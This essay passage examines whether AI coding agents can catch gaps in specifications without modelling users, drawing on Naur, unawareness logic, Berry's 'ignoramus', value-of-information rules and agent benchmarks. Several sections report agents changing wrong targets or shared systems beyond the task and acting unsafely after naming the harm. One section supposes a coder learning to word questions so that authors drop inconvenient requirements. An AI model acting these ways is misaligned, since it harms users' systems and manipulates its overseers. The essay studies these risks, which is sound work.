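Even for external gaps, premise 3 does not distinguish between three ways of using a model of purposes and consequences. A coder can have the model, as the exceptional engineers in Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe's study did. A coder can also consult someone else's model or follow a rule written by someone who had one.

Naur's example shows how consulting can work without noticing. Group B did not suspect that its designs were bad, but it routinely submitted them for review, and group A recognised the problems. The numbered argument works only if a coder must notice a gap before anyone can be consulted about it, but a company can arrange the consultation in advance. After the lander was lost, JPL similarly recommended requiring engineers to attend any review of software that works with their equipment. If that had been the practice in June 1997,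 the programmers would not have needed a reason to call the sensor engineer.

Routine consultation takes a lot of the experts' time, however, because they have to look at sound designs as well as faulty ones. Ron Jeffries, commenting on Johnson's page, recommends making domain experts available to developers rather than writing domain models for them. Someone replying imagines a general refusing a request to spend time with the developers.

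A rule requires less of the experts. JPL also recommended a checklist for planning tests, with an entry requiring engineers to test the software's logic with momentary or spurious signals. A programmer who followed it would have tried a sensor that indicates touchdown for a moment and then stops, and would have found the flaw without knowing anything about legs, parachutes or Mars. The people who wrote the entry knew what spurious signals can do, and they included just enough of that knowledge to prompt the test.

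Naur would object that rules can't do this in general. Someone who has a theory recognises that a new situation is relevantly like an old one, and he held that nobody can state such similarities as criteria, just as nobody can state what makes two faces or two tunes alike. He also adopted Ryle's argument that intelligent behaviour can't consist in following rules. People can follow a rule well or badly, so if intelligence consisted in following rules, following them well would require further rules, and so on without end.

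The regress shows that rules can't be the whole of competence, but it leaves open whether a rule could have caught the false touchdown signal or could catch a refund without a second approval. Premise 3, as stated, requires rules to fail on particular gaps, and they plainly succeed on some. They do worse on kinds of gaps that no rule writer has encountered, and Naur's point about similarity is persuasive there.

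His comparison with faces is also weaker now, because software has learned to recognise faces and tunes from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. An AI coder trained on many tickets and the faults that users later reported might similarly learn to flag payments that lack an approval step. One could say that it had acquired a model of how companies handle money, or that it was following a very complicated rule. The choice of words matters little unless a defender of premise 3 counts anything that reliably flags gaps as having a model. The premise would then be true by definition, and we could no longer use it to decide whether the coder has to reason about users.

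Consultation and rules weaken the dilemma, because a company that can't broaden the programmer's view may still be able to catch omissions another way. Checklists, typed interfaces, uncertainty estimates and a separate reviewer are all attempts to do this, but each must be shown to catch gaps that only information outside the specification would reveal.

### How narrow is narrow?

Premise 4 is true of the narrow coder by definition. Whether it is true of any actual coder depends on how much that coder's consequence model covers. Developers can extend the model in steps, first to the payment gateway, then to other software at the company, and finally to the company's rules for its employees.

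The first two extensions barely affect the worry about AI safety. A coder can predict how a gateway responds to a repeated request without having beliefs about its own managers. So a company can extend a coder partway, catch some external gaps and keep most of the benefit of narrowness. The dilemma is sharpest for gaps that involve people, such as the customer who paid on Monday or the employee who approves a refund alone.

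Premise 4 is also ambiguous for language models, because a system may lack a model or have one and not use it. If a language model ignores approval limits it has read about, that may be because it was told to stick to the ticket, and a different instruction ("list what a company would normally require before paying this") might be enough to get it to use that knowledge. This makes premise 5 less secure, but it also weakens the case for the narrow coder. A company can't be sure that a coder with an unused representation of its managers won't make plans about them, so the company gives up less by widening the coder than the dilemma suggests.

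### Predicting consequences and choosing them

Suppose the argument succeeds for gaps that involve people, and some part of the system has to predict how the code will affect customers and clerks. It doesn't follow that any part has to choose its actions to bring about results for them.

Yudkowsky gives a description of goal-directed problem solving that helps to separate the two. A search goes through candidate actions. One function works out the result of each, another scores the results, and the search returns a candidate with a high score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set up the discussion, summarises what he calls consequentialism as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". Let result(x, w) be the predicted result of x in situation w. Then the two tasks look like this:

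- Noticing a gap: given code c that follows S, is there a situation w in which result(c, w) fails R?
- Choosing for effects: of the actions a that are open to the system in situation w, which gives the highest score for result(a, w)?

Noticing an omission and choosing an action both use predictions and involve a search. Noticing holds the code fixed and searches through situations, such as a transfer that arrives on a Monday or a runway covered in water. It ends with a yes or no, and perhaps an example. Choosing searches through the system's own possible actions and ends with the system doing something. A reviewer that only noticed omissions would need to know a good deal about clerks and customers, but it would not try to get them to do anything.

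One objection is that a coder has to ask as well as notice, and asking is an action chosen for its effects. The coder asks because it expects an answer and wants the better code that will result. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about science. Observing may be passive, but designing an experiment involves planning, weighing the value of information, and searching for a set-up whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses. Asking whoever wrote the ticket a clarifying question looks like a small experiment of this kind.

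The rejoinder is right about some ways of asking but not others. A coder could follow a fixed rule to send the author a standard message whenever it finds a situation where the code fails the requirement. Like every output of an AI system, the message has effects (a point Yudkowsky also makes), but the coder hasn't compared those effects with anything, just as a smoke alarm wakes people up without choosing to. Whoever wrote the rule did the outcome-directed reasoning when they chose it for its effects.

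Under a fixed rule, though, the coder asks about a misplaced full stop as readily as about a double refund, and the author will soon stop reading the questions. To do better, the coder has to judge whether an answer is worth the interruption, which means comparing the effects of asking with the effects of carrying on. This is choice by outcomes, but it can be very limited, with two options, a set wording and no consideration of effects beyond the arrival of the answer. It becomes more worrying if the coder can also decide whom to ask, when, and in what words. It might then learn that a question put late on a Friday gets a quick "yes, fine", or that a certain phrasing makes the author drop an inconvenient requirement. The rejoinder therefore establishes that useful asking needs some choice by outcomes, but leaves open how much.

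Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a system's ability to reason about causing things in the world, in order to achieve goals, can stay limited. Ngo thinks a system can have a little or a lot of this ability, depending partly on its training. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the underlying machinery, just as nobody can train a system to be very good at driving red cars without giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones. By analogy, a coder that predicts how people respond to software, and decides whether to ask based on the results, already has the parts it would need to choose its words based on their results. Yudkowsky did allow that reasoning about causes within one preprogrammed domain, in a separable part of the system, would be an intermediate step.

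Ngo supported his view by pointing to GPT-3, a language model that could do a fair amount of reasoning while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Present coding agents support it less, because an agent that runs its code, reads the errors and makes changes until the tests pass is already choosing actions by their results, even if those results lie entirely inside a computer. A narrow coder of this kind pursues outcomes, even though it predicts only a narrow range of things. If its developers widen its predictions to include clerks and customers so that it can notice external gaps, they give it a wider range of outcomes to pursue. They could avoid that by having one system make the predictions and another write the code, or by training the coder to use its predictions about people only to raise questions. Either way, the assurance now has to come from controlling what the system does with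 its predictions, rather than from the coder's ignorance of people.

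## Knowing that something is missing without knowing what

A programmer who has never thought of a double refund can still suspect that a four-line ticket about refunds leaves something out. Such a suspicion would be useful to a company that wants to confine its programmer to the specification, because the programmer could report it and let somebody else find out what was missing. In Plato's *Meno*, Meno doubts that anyone can search for something without knowing what it is. He asks Socrates how he will look for virtue, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates the puzzle as a dilemma. People don't need to inquire into what they already know, and they can't inquire into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for. A common reply is that people can search with only a description, as a detective looks for whoever broke the window without having a name.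 The programmer has a description too, "something this ticket leaves out", but it gives very little guidance on what to look for.

### Unawareness

A programmer can ask whether the shop limits refunds only if the idea of a limit has occurred to them. Economists and logicians call it unawareness when someone has never thought of a possibility.

The standard model of knowledge has trouble describing someone who knows that something is missing without knowing what. In that model, a person regards some states of the world as possible and knows whatever is true in all of them. The person therefore knows every logical truth and every consequence of what they know. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, offered several remedies. One adds awareness to the model, so that a person must be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. What is true in all the states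 a person considers possible then counts only as implicit knowledge, and it becomes explicit when the person is also aware of it. For example, a programmer may know that replies can get lost and that the gateway pays on every new request. The programmer then knows implicitly that a retry can pay twice, but knows it explicitly only once the idea of a double payment has come up.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) asked in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* whether the standard model could represent unawareness without anything added to it. In their example, someone signs a contract to have a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations forbid the planned driveway. He doesn't know about the obstacle, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know about it.

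They lay down three conditions that any notion of unawareness should meet. Let E be the event that the customer receives the refund twice.

1. *Plausibility.* A coder who is unaware of E doesn't know that E has happened, and doesn't know that it doesn't know this.
2. *KU introspection.* A coder never knows that it is unaware of E.
3. *AU introspection.* A coder who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

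The standard model brings a fourth condition with it, called necessitation, which is that the coder always knows trivial truths such as "either it is raining or it isn't". In symbols, Ω is the set of all states, and a trivial truth holds in every one of them. K(E) is the set of states in which the coder knows E, U(E) the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ means "all the other states". The four conditions can't hold together unless the coder is aware of everything:

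1. Suppose that in some state the coder is unaware of E.
2. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of U(E), its own unawareness.
3. Plausibility applies to U(E) as it does to any event, so the coder doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E).
4. By KU introspection, the coder never knows U(E). "The coder doesn't know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, and the model can't distinguish it from a trivial truth.
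5. So the coder fails to know a trivial truth, which necessitation forbids. The state supposed at the start can't exist.

In one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Here ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∅ is the empty set. Dekel and colleagues also show that giving up necessitation helps little if the agent still knows whatever follows from what it knows, because an agent that is unaware of even one thing then knows nothing.

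Their story about Sherlock Holmes and Watson suggests keeping AU introspection, even though it may look like the condition to drop. The dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if a strange dog does. One night both are silent, from which Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson still regards all three cases as possible. He doesn't know that there was a burglar, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so the burglar seems not to have occurred to him. In the standard model, however, Watson is aware that he is unaware of precisely the burglar, which makes no sense.

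Dekel and colleagues trace the trouble to using the same states to describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. If the agent hasn't thought of something, it should be missing from the second description, neither true nor false there. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) build a more general model that allows for unawareness by using several sets of states, some with richer vocabularies than others. The coder's set would contain "the refund succeeded" and "the refund failed". A payments engineer's would also contain "the refund succeeded and the reply got lost".

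Some researchers dispute the claim in the theorem's title. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the proof doesn't establish it, and that only one of three notions of awareness may be beyond the standard model. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that an agent with real unawareness violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the model. Dekel and colleagues had considered a model without necessitation, but rejected it because its agent could be aware of a statement and still not know that the statement implies itself.

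For the coder, this dispute about the right mathematics matters less than KU introspection, which rules out less than it seems to. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of. What they find unreasonable is that he should know which event it is. The difference lies in the order of the words:

- The coder knows that there is an event of which it is unaware.
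- There is an event of which the coder knows that it is unaware.

Only the second contradicts KU introspection. Later logics of awareness add quantifiers, expressions for "there is" and "for all", so that the first can be true while the second is false. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø apply the idea to decision theory, where a person's list of possible results can include an entry for results they can't yet describe. So a coder can coherently believe "this ticket probably omits something about payments" without having the double refund in mind.

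### What a vague suspicion is good for

The coder could get that belief from a record of past tickets. Suppose 35 of the shop's last 50 tickets about payments needed a correction after release, each time because of a fact the ticket didn't mention, compared with one in 50 tickets about page layout. A coder that knows only these figures can be 70% confident that the refund ticket omits something. It doesn't have to think about customers or clerks, although somebody had to trace the 35 failures to their causes. To this extent, a coder can suspect an external gap without a model of purposes, contrary to the argument's third premise.

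The belief is weak because it is the same for every ticket about payments. If the next 50 tickets are like the last 50, the coder will give 50 warnings, 15 of them false, and won't be able to tell which 15.

With so little to go on, the coder can ask a general question: "Does this ticket leave out anything about payments?" But the ticket's author then has to search for the omission, and has already written down everything that came to mind. In *Unknown knowns*, Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011) use the title phrase to mean tacit knowledge, such as what a customer knows but hasn't told the engineers. The clerk who set up the accounting program knows that it reads receipts, but probably wouldn't think of this as a fact about refunds. Much also depends on whom the coder asks. *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness* describes an experiment in which postgraduate students gathered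 requirements through open interviews. The students' own knowledge of the subject had a small effect on how well they did, while the person they interviewed had a large effect. The useful part of the coder's belief is therefore the word "payments", because it suggests asking whoever looks after the gateway.

A request for review would probably achieve more. Someone who knows the gateway and reads the finished code will see that it sends a second request after ten seconds, without having to guess what the coder might be worried about. But review would take an expert's time on every ticket about payments, including the 15 that were complete.

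The coder could also refuse the ticket, or write the code but withhold it from release until somebody signs off on it. Either choice prevents the double refund only while it lasts, and a manager in a hurry may sign off. Neither helps anyone discover the problem.

From the suspicion alone, the coder can't form a targeted question, such as "what should happen if the gateway has paid but its reply got lost?" The coder can't write a test either, since a test needs a particular input and its correct result. The second half of Meno's puzzle also returns. Suppose the author answers the general question by saying that refunds above 500 euros need a second approval. The coder has learned something true and important about payments, and it fits the description of what was missing. The double refund fits that description equally well and is still in the code. With only the description to go on, the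 coder can't tell whether to stop asking.

How serious this is depends on why the coder is unaware. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor fifty years before their time who was unaware of AIDS because she hadn't conceived of such a disease. Telling her that she was overlooking something would hardly have led her to it. A language model that overlooks the double refund is usually in a better position, because its training data covers lost replies and repeated payments. For such a model, "something about payments" can prompt a search through the ways payments go wrong, which may well lead to the targeted question. But the suspicion then works by broadening the coder's view to include what happens at the gateway. Without that search, measuring how far several of the model's answers disagree won't reveal the problem if none of them touches on it.

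### Berry's ignoramus

Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, argued in *The Importance of Ignorance in Requirements Engineering* (1995) that a project needs some ignorance. Experts in a field share assumptions that they no longer notice and so don't state. Someone ignorant of the field has to ask what Berry calls "so-called stupid questions", which bring those assumptions into the open. The project also needs experts to answer them.

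The idea came from Berry's own consulting. Berry (1996), *Importance of Ignorance*, says that he and Orna Berry had practised "ignorance hiding" on several projects since about 1980. When a client used a technical notion he didn't understand, he treated it as a sealed unit, trusted that the client knew how it worked, and wrote the specification around it. In slides on the history of formal methods, Berry (2019) recalls that he first credited his success to this technique and to a way of checking the client's sentences. He counted it as an error if the same verb appeared with different numbers or kinds of objects. On the refund ticket, he would have objected if one line had said "refund an amount to a customer" and another "refund an order". By 1994 he had decided that the real cause of his success was the ignorance he had been trying to hide.

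Berry, Niknafs and Mehrotra (2012), in slides also titled *Importance of Ignorance*, want every team of requirements analysts to include at least one person who is ignorant of the domain but good with computing and language, plus at least one expert from the client. Smith (2024), in *How RSEs Can Improve Project Quality*, recommends the same role to research software engineers, the programmers who work with scientists. He reports that on a project about the corrosion of bridges, such an "educated ignoramus" found a calculation error related to unit conversion. This is a real success, but a modest one for the question here, because an outsider can find a mistake in units, like the missing unit on the refund ticket, without learning about bridges.

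Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, put the idea to the test. They needed a subject that people either knew well or didn't know at all, and chose word processing for languages such as Persian and Hebrew, where the text runs from right to left but numerals and English terms run from left to right. Across two experiments they formed forty teams of three students, ten teams for each possible number of members ignorant of the subject. Every team heard a half-hour lecture on reading such text and then had half an hour to list ideas for what a word processor should do. Evaluators who didn't know which team an idea came from judged whether it was relevant, feasible and innovative. The first three columns of results are medians per team:

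| Ignorant members | Ideas | Relevant ideas | Feasible ideas | Computer science students (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7.25 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 16 | 8.25 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 17 | 6.75 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

In these figures, ignorance of the subject seems to help, at least with the total number of ideas and the number of feasible ones. But the mix of ignorant and knowledgeable members had no statistically significant effect by itself on the number of ideas of any kind. A computing education had a significant effect on the total and on the numbers of feasible and innovative ideas. The two factors are hard to separate because the teams that knew the subject best had the fewest computer scientists, as the last column shows. Few computing students at Waterloo spoke a right-to-left language, so the researchers had admitted students from other technical subjects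 to the second experiment. The first experiment on its own, with only computing students, had given some evidence in favour of mixed teams.

Niknafs and Berry still conclude that an ignorant member with a computing background makes a team more effective, which is more than their combined analysis supports. The analysis doesn't refute them either, because with forty teams, the test on the total number of ideas had only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed. In the experiments, teams thought of features for a new word processor, which is a different task from reading a specification and noticing what it lacks. The researchers leave inspection of specifications to future work. However, they describe an earlier inspection experiment by Carver and colleagues in which students from outside computing found defects better than computing students did.

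### Can a coder be ignorant in the right way?

Berry's mechanism would be useful even if it worked only sometimes, because it offers a way around Meno's paradox. An outsider reads that the program should skip invoices marked "paid", doesn't understand how an invoice comes to be marked, and asks. The outsider doesn't need to know about bank transfers or Fridays, because confusion about a particular word in the ticket is enough to prompt a specific question about an unknown fact. The line about retrying after ten seconds could work the same way. Someone who asks why a gateway would fail to answer may learn that the answer sometimes gets lost, and from there it is one step to discovering the double refund. On Mars Polar Lander, an outsider might have asked why the program waited for two touchdown readings when one ought to be enough.

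This may not support the division of labour, because an ignoramus and a narrow coder lack different things, even though the division also pairs someone who knows little about the domain with experts who are willing to answer. Berry's ignoramus works among the requirements analysts, knows few facts about the client's world and wants to understand it. A narrow coder may know plenty of facts but doesn't try to connect them with the ticket. To write the reminder program, it needs to know only that the database has a field called "paid" with the values true and false. The field exists and the code runs, so nothing puzzles the coder. When the text does leave a choice open, a coder that fills it with the most common option does so before anyone can ask about it.

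Language models have a further difficulty because they are ignorant of so little. A model has been trained on so many descriptions of invoices that it treats "marked paid" as clear and probably gives it the meaning it has at most companies. It makes assumptions as readily as an expert would, but without an expert's knowledge of this particular wholesaler. Reluctance to ask plays no part here, though Niknafs and Berry suspect it does in people, since someone with low self-esteem may keep quiet for fear of looking stupid.

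A coding agent that keeps no memory between tickets comes to the wholesaler as a newcomer every time, which might give it one advantage over a person. Niknafs and Berry quote P. Burkinshaw, who told a 1969 NATO conference on software engineering that an "intelligent ignoramus" would find many holes in a system's documentation. He added that intelligent people don't stay ignorant for long, which makes their ignorance precious. The company could try to use the agent's ignorance by telling it to write down where each value it reads comes from and whether the ticket says so. For the reminder program, the agent would have to write something like "paid: set when the money arrives (my assumption)". The agent still wouldn't have noticed a problem, but anyone from the accounts department who read that line would. On the refund ticket, the agent wouldn't write a line about a second approval, because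 the function doesn't read any value that stands for one.

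## Deciding whether a gap is worth a question

A coding agent that writes down every assumption will produce a long list even for the refund ticket. The list might include the unit of `amount`, the gateway's response to a repeated request and the wording of a log message. Nobody at the shop will answer that many questions, so the agent has to pick the few worth somebody's time.

Asking well takes four abilities, and the coder needs all of them to handle the double refund. It has to notice that a lost reply followed by a retry could pay the customer twice. It has to judge that this matters more than the log. It has to know who can answer, probably the person who looks after the gateway rather than the ticket's author. And it has to ask something that person can answer. Someone in a hurry will say a quick yes to "Is the retry all right?" but will need a fact to answer "If the gateway has paid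 but its reply gets lost, will a second request pay again?"

The argument that a narrow coder can't reliably notice what to hand back doesn't distinguish between these abilities, and it is stronger for some than for others. A company can list who is responsible for what, developers can train a model to ask answerable questions, and internal gaps are visible in the ticket's text. The argument is strongest for judging how much a gap matters, because that depends on the consequences, even when the gap is obvious. Any careful reader can see that `amount` has no unit. But confusing cents with euros costs nothing in a training exercise with play money, and it can cost thousands in a shop where nobody checks refunds until the end of the month.

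### What an answer is worth

Decision theory has a measure for this, the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to an AI agent that can either put a question to its user or act on what it already believes. The value of a question q is the expected utility of acting after the answer, minus the best expected utility available without it:

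VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and P(y) is the probability of each. EU(a) is the expected utility of action a given what the agent believes now, EU(a | y) is the same after hearing y, and "max" means the agent picks the best action in each case. If asking lowers utility by c, the agent should ask when VoI(q) is greater than c.

A simpler rule follows if a question has one right answer and whoever replies will give it. Let p be the chance that the coder's best guess is wrong and L the loss if it is. A right guess loses nothing. Acting on the guess then has an expected utility of −p × L. After the answer the coder acts correctly and loses nothing, so the value of the question is 0 − (−p × L), and the coder should ask when

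p × L > c

Suppose a question takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, which costs the shop 5 euros. This number and those below are invented. A wrong unit costs 20 euros because an employee spots the first refund of 40 cents and spends half an hour fixing it. The double refund costs 10,000 euros because nobody notices it for months.

| The coder's guess | p | L (euros) | p × L | Ask? | p × L if L is always 50 | Ask? |
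|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `amount` is in euros | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | yes | 15 | yes |
| The log can say "refund sent" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | no | 25 | yes |
| A repeated request won't pay twice | 0.02 | 10,000 | 200 | yes | 1 | no |

A coder that assumes a loss of 50 euros for every gap asks about the log but not about the double refund. With L fixed, the rule becomes "ask when p is above 0.1", so the coder asks about the gaps it is least sure of. It would make both mistakes even if it estimated every p perfectly.

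It can often estimate p from the material it has, for example by checking whether its own attempts at the ticket disagree, or by looking at how the existing code stores prices. But it can't learn from the ticket or the code that a double refund would go unnoticed for months, because that depends on how the shop keeps its books.

Dong and colleagues' experiments show how much L contributes once somebody supplies it. In one, an agent played two versions of a guessing game, earning 1 point for a correct animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis. Using the full formula, it reached a utility of 14.14 at a low cost per question. The best competing rule, which kept asking until the agent's confidence passed a fixed level that the researchers had tuned by hand, reached 11.49. The experiment is good evidence that an agent should weigh stakes, but because the researchers also chose the point values,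 it doesn't show that an agent can find out what the stakes are.

The short rule works in euros, which suits a shop that can absorb a loss of 10,000. For anyone who can't, a rare disaster matters more than its average cost suggests, and the value of an answer is harder to measure. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines that value in two ways, as the expected increase in utility and as the most that one should pay for the answer. In the setting it studies, its results count against the first definition when attitude to risk is important. The short rule also ignores timing, although an interruption does more harm at some moments than at others.

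L also depends on what happens after a wrong guess. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also considers that the user may correct the agent afterwards. If corrections are easy, the agent often gains nothing by asking first. The shop can reword a log line in a minute, but to correct a double refund it has to discover the payment and then persuade a customer to return the money.

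The short rule assumes that no course of action is safe under both answers, but a coder that has noticed the double refund may have one. If the gateway accepts idempotency keys, the coder can attach the same key to the retry with little effort, and the question is no longer worth even 5 euros, let alone 200. The full formula accounts for this by giving a higher value to the "best action without the answer". Some gaps therefore need no question once a competent coder has noticed them. This favours the narrow coder in the case of the gateway, but not in the approval of large refunds, where the coder can't supply the second person.

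### Telling facts that matter from facts that don't

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured judging gaps separately from noticing them. They gave AI agents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, with some relevant facts missing from the request and the records. A simulated operator, modelled on 79 sessions with human participants, had those facts and answered questions.

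For each missing fact, a solver calculated how much could be lost by not knowing it. The solver compared the problem in which the fact holds with the problem in which it doesn't, and found the plan whose worse result across the two was least bad. The loss that remained measured how much the fact mattered, and it is zero if the same plan is best either way. The researchers then paired many of the facts that mattered with similar-sounding facts that didn't. In one task, the requirement that vehicle 1 be back by 10:00 changed the best plan, but the requirement that vehicle 2 be back by 10:40 did not.

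Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the look-alikes that didn't. A fourth model hardly asked any. On the main group of large tasks, the preference for useful facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four, asked roughly eleven questions per task there and learned only 37% of what it needed. Over all 43 tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. It planned well when it received every fact at the start, with an average loss of 0.03, compared with 0.60 when it had to ask, on a scale from 0 for a perfect plan to 1 for a useless one.

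These agents had their own solver and could have tested how an earlier return for vehicle 1 would change the route. So letting a coder see more consequences may not be enough to make it ask about the right ones.

The tasks also show that L for one gap can depend on how the other gaps are filled. In the same routing problem, a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes made no difference to an agent that knew only the records, but it mattered once the agent had the other missing facts. Similarly, if the coder working on the refund ticket decides to reject any amount above the price paid, confusing the units can no longer pay out 4,000 euros for a 40-euro order, so the loss from guessing the unit falls.

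Tang and colleagues had their operators answer only questions about a specific object. An agent could therefore learn the fact that changed the plan by asking "when does vehicle 1 have to be back?" but not by asking "Any other constraints?" Real colleagues don't have to follow this rule, though a ticket's author may be no more helpful when asked a general question.

### Letting someone else supply the loss

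A defender of the narrow coder can accept all this and reply that the coder doesn't have to work out L, because people who know the consequences can supply it in advance. Makers of aircraft software already work this way. Their main standard, DO-178C, has five levels that set how rigorously a team must develop and test a program. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, explains that a safety assessment of the whole system determines the level from the consequences of a failure, before the standard applies. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, while software with no effect on safety has none to meet. DASA, the regulator of Australian military aviation, likewise leaves it to the aircraft's safety programme to determine a program's worst credible failure. A report for the US regulator, the FAA, gives the standard's reliance on a separate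 safety process as its first observation on the standard's adequacy.

Under the standard, a requirement is "derived" if the software team adds it because nothing in the system's requirements leads directly to it. According to *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers*, a guide by the consultancy AFuzion, all derived requirements must go back to the safety process for independent review, without the team first deciding whether they are important. This takes a great deal of reviewing, which is easier to justify for an airliner than for a web shop.

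*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces a prompt that lets a coding agent edit files and run tests freely but requires confirmation before it deletes branches, drops database tables, sends messages or changes shared permissions. The prompt includes a rough estimate that pausing does little harm and an unwanted action can do a lot. But the rule covers only the agent's own actions, not the later effects of the code it writes. The agent can write a refund function without asking, because that counts as editing a file, even though the function will pay out the shop's money after the agent has finished.

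The shop would need a rule about what the code will do, such as "always ask about money, deletion and permissions". The rule could set the loss L at 10,000 euros in those three categories and at 1 euro for everything else. At a cost of 5 euros per question and a p of 0.02, any loss above 250 euros justifies asking, so whoever writes the rule only has to get the order of magnitude right.

On the refund ticket, the rule works well for the amount above the price and for the missing unit. Both gaps are visible in the text and plainly concern money, so the coder asks. The rule would also work for the double refund if the coder suspected it even slightly, since 2% of 10,000 is far more than 5. But a coder that sees nothing beyond the program's interface has no such suspicion, so it sets p to zero, the product is zero, and it doesn't ask.

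The second approval for refunds above 500 euros has the same problem, except that the word "permissions" might lead a coder to ask who may order a refund, even though nothing in the ticket had raised a doubt. The rule would then work as a checklist, prompting a question even if the coder hasn't noticed a gap.

The conflict between returning a receipt and raising an error falls under "everything else", so the coder picks one. If it returns a receipt for a failed refund, customer service may tell the customer their money is on its way. The shop could avoid this by counting everything in a refund function as money, but then the coder would also ask about the log.

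The rule does worst on the accounting program that reads the receipts. The wording of a receipt looks as harmless as the wording of a log line, so the coder counts the loss as 1 euro and doesn't ask, and the refunds never reach the books. The categories sort gaps by what they are about, but the damage here depends on what uses the text. The rule's author would have needed to know about the accounting program to make an exception for it.

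### UnderSpecBench

Rules about loss also depend on coders responding to it. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents take more care when an action could do more damage. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks include deleting an old branch of the code, restarting a service or withdrawing a release. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

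They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, or 2,208 in all, by varying three things:

- *Intent clarity* (four levels): how explicitly the user describes the action and the setting.
- *Target certainty* (four levels): whether the instruction names one object or uses a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several.
- *Blast radius* (two levels): whether the action affects a contained area or a shared or live system, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

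The environment and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions. The agents ran in isolated containers without needing confirmation for each command. A program compared the state of the environment before and after. An agent succeeded safely if it did what the user intended and nothing more. It crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of a model and the software that runs it, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. Depending on the combination, the agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0–46.3% of all runs.

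Uncertainty about the target had by far the largest effect. Among runs where the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% with a uniquely named target to 8.6% with the vaguest description. The share that hit a wrong target rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the intended action reduced safe success less, from 50.9% to 29.4%.

The extent of the possible damage made little difference to how the agents behaved. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and in 64.0% when it would not. The safe success rates among those runs were 42.4% and 43.0%, respectively, and refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. Claude Code with Haiku, the combination that asked most often, asked in 42.0% of low-damage runs and 47.1% of high-damage runs.

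Some of this indifference is reasonable, because when an instruction is perfectly clear, p is close to zero and the agent should act however large L is. But half of the instructions were at the two vaguest levels of target certainty. An agent that followed p × L would have held back on many of those when a live system was at stake, which should have produced a much larger gap than 1.5 percentage points. The agents behaved roughly like the coder that assumes a loss of 50 euros in every case.

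Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent that doesn't know which branch to delete can see the candidates and ask which one the user means, while a larger blast radius signals danger without pointing to a missing fact to ask about. This explanation fits the finding that agents asked more as the target became less certain. The software around the model also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own Codex program and in 10.5% under the open-source OpenCode, possibly because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask.

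The evidence has limits. Two of the three models are small, the study tested only two levels of blast radius, and running without confirmation may encourage an agent to proceed. Ji and colleagues also didn't test whether the agents had recognised the danger, so an agent that ignored a live system may have missed it or may have noticed it and carried on.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, tried to separate noticing a risk from acting on it. They stopped recorded agent sessions just before a risky step, changed one feature of the situation and had 20 models write the next thought and the next action. In one session, a user asks for a computer to be shut down at midnight. The computer runs a video editor in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in the changed one. The most common unsafe pattern was for a model to write a thought that didn't mention the risk and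 then act as requested. Models generally behaved more safely when they recognised the risk, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, still acted unsafely about half the time when it spelled out the harm that would follow.

Both failures occur, though in most unsafe cases the stakes apparently never came up. The measure of recognition is fairly weak, since the models that graded the thoughts agreed with human judges only 68% of the time. More thinking may not help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer clarifying questions at higher reasoning effort.

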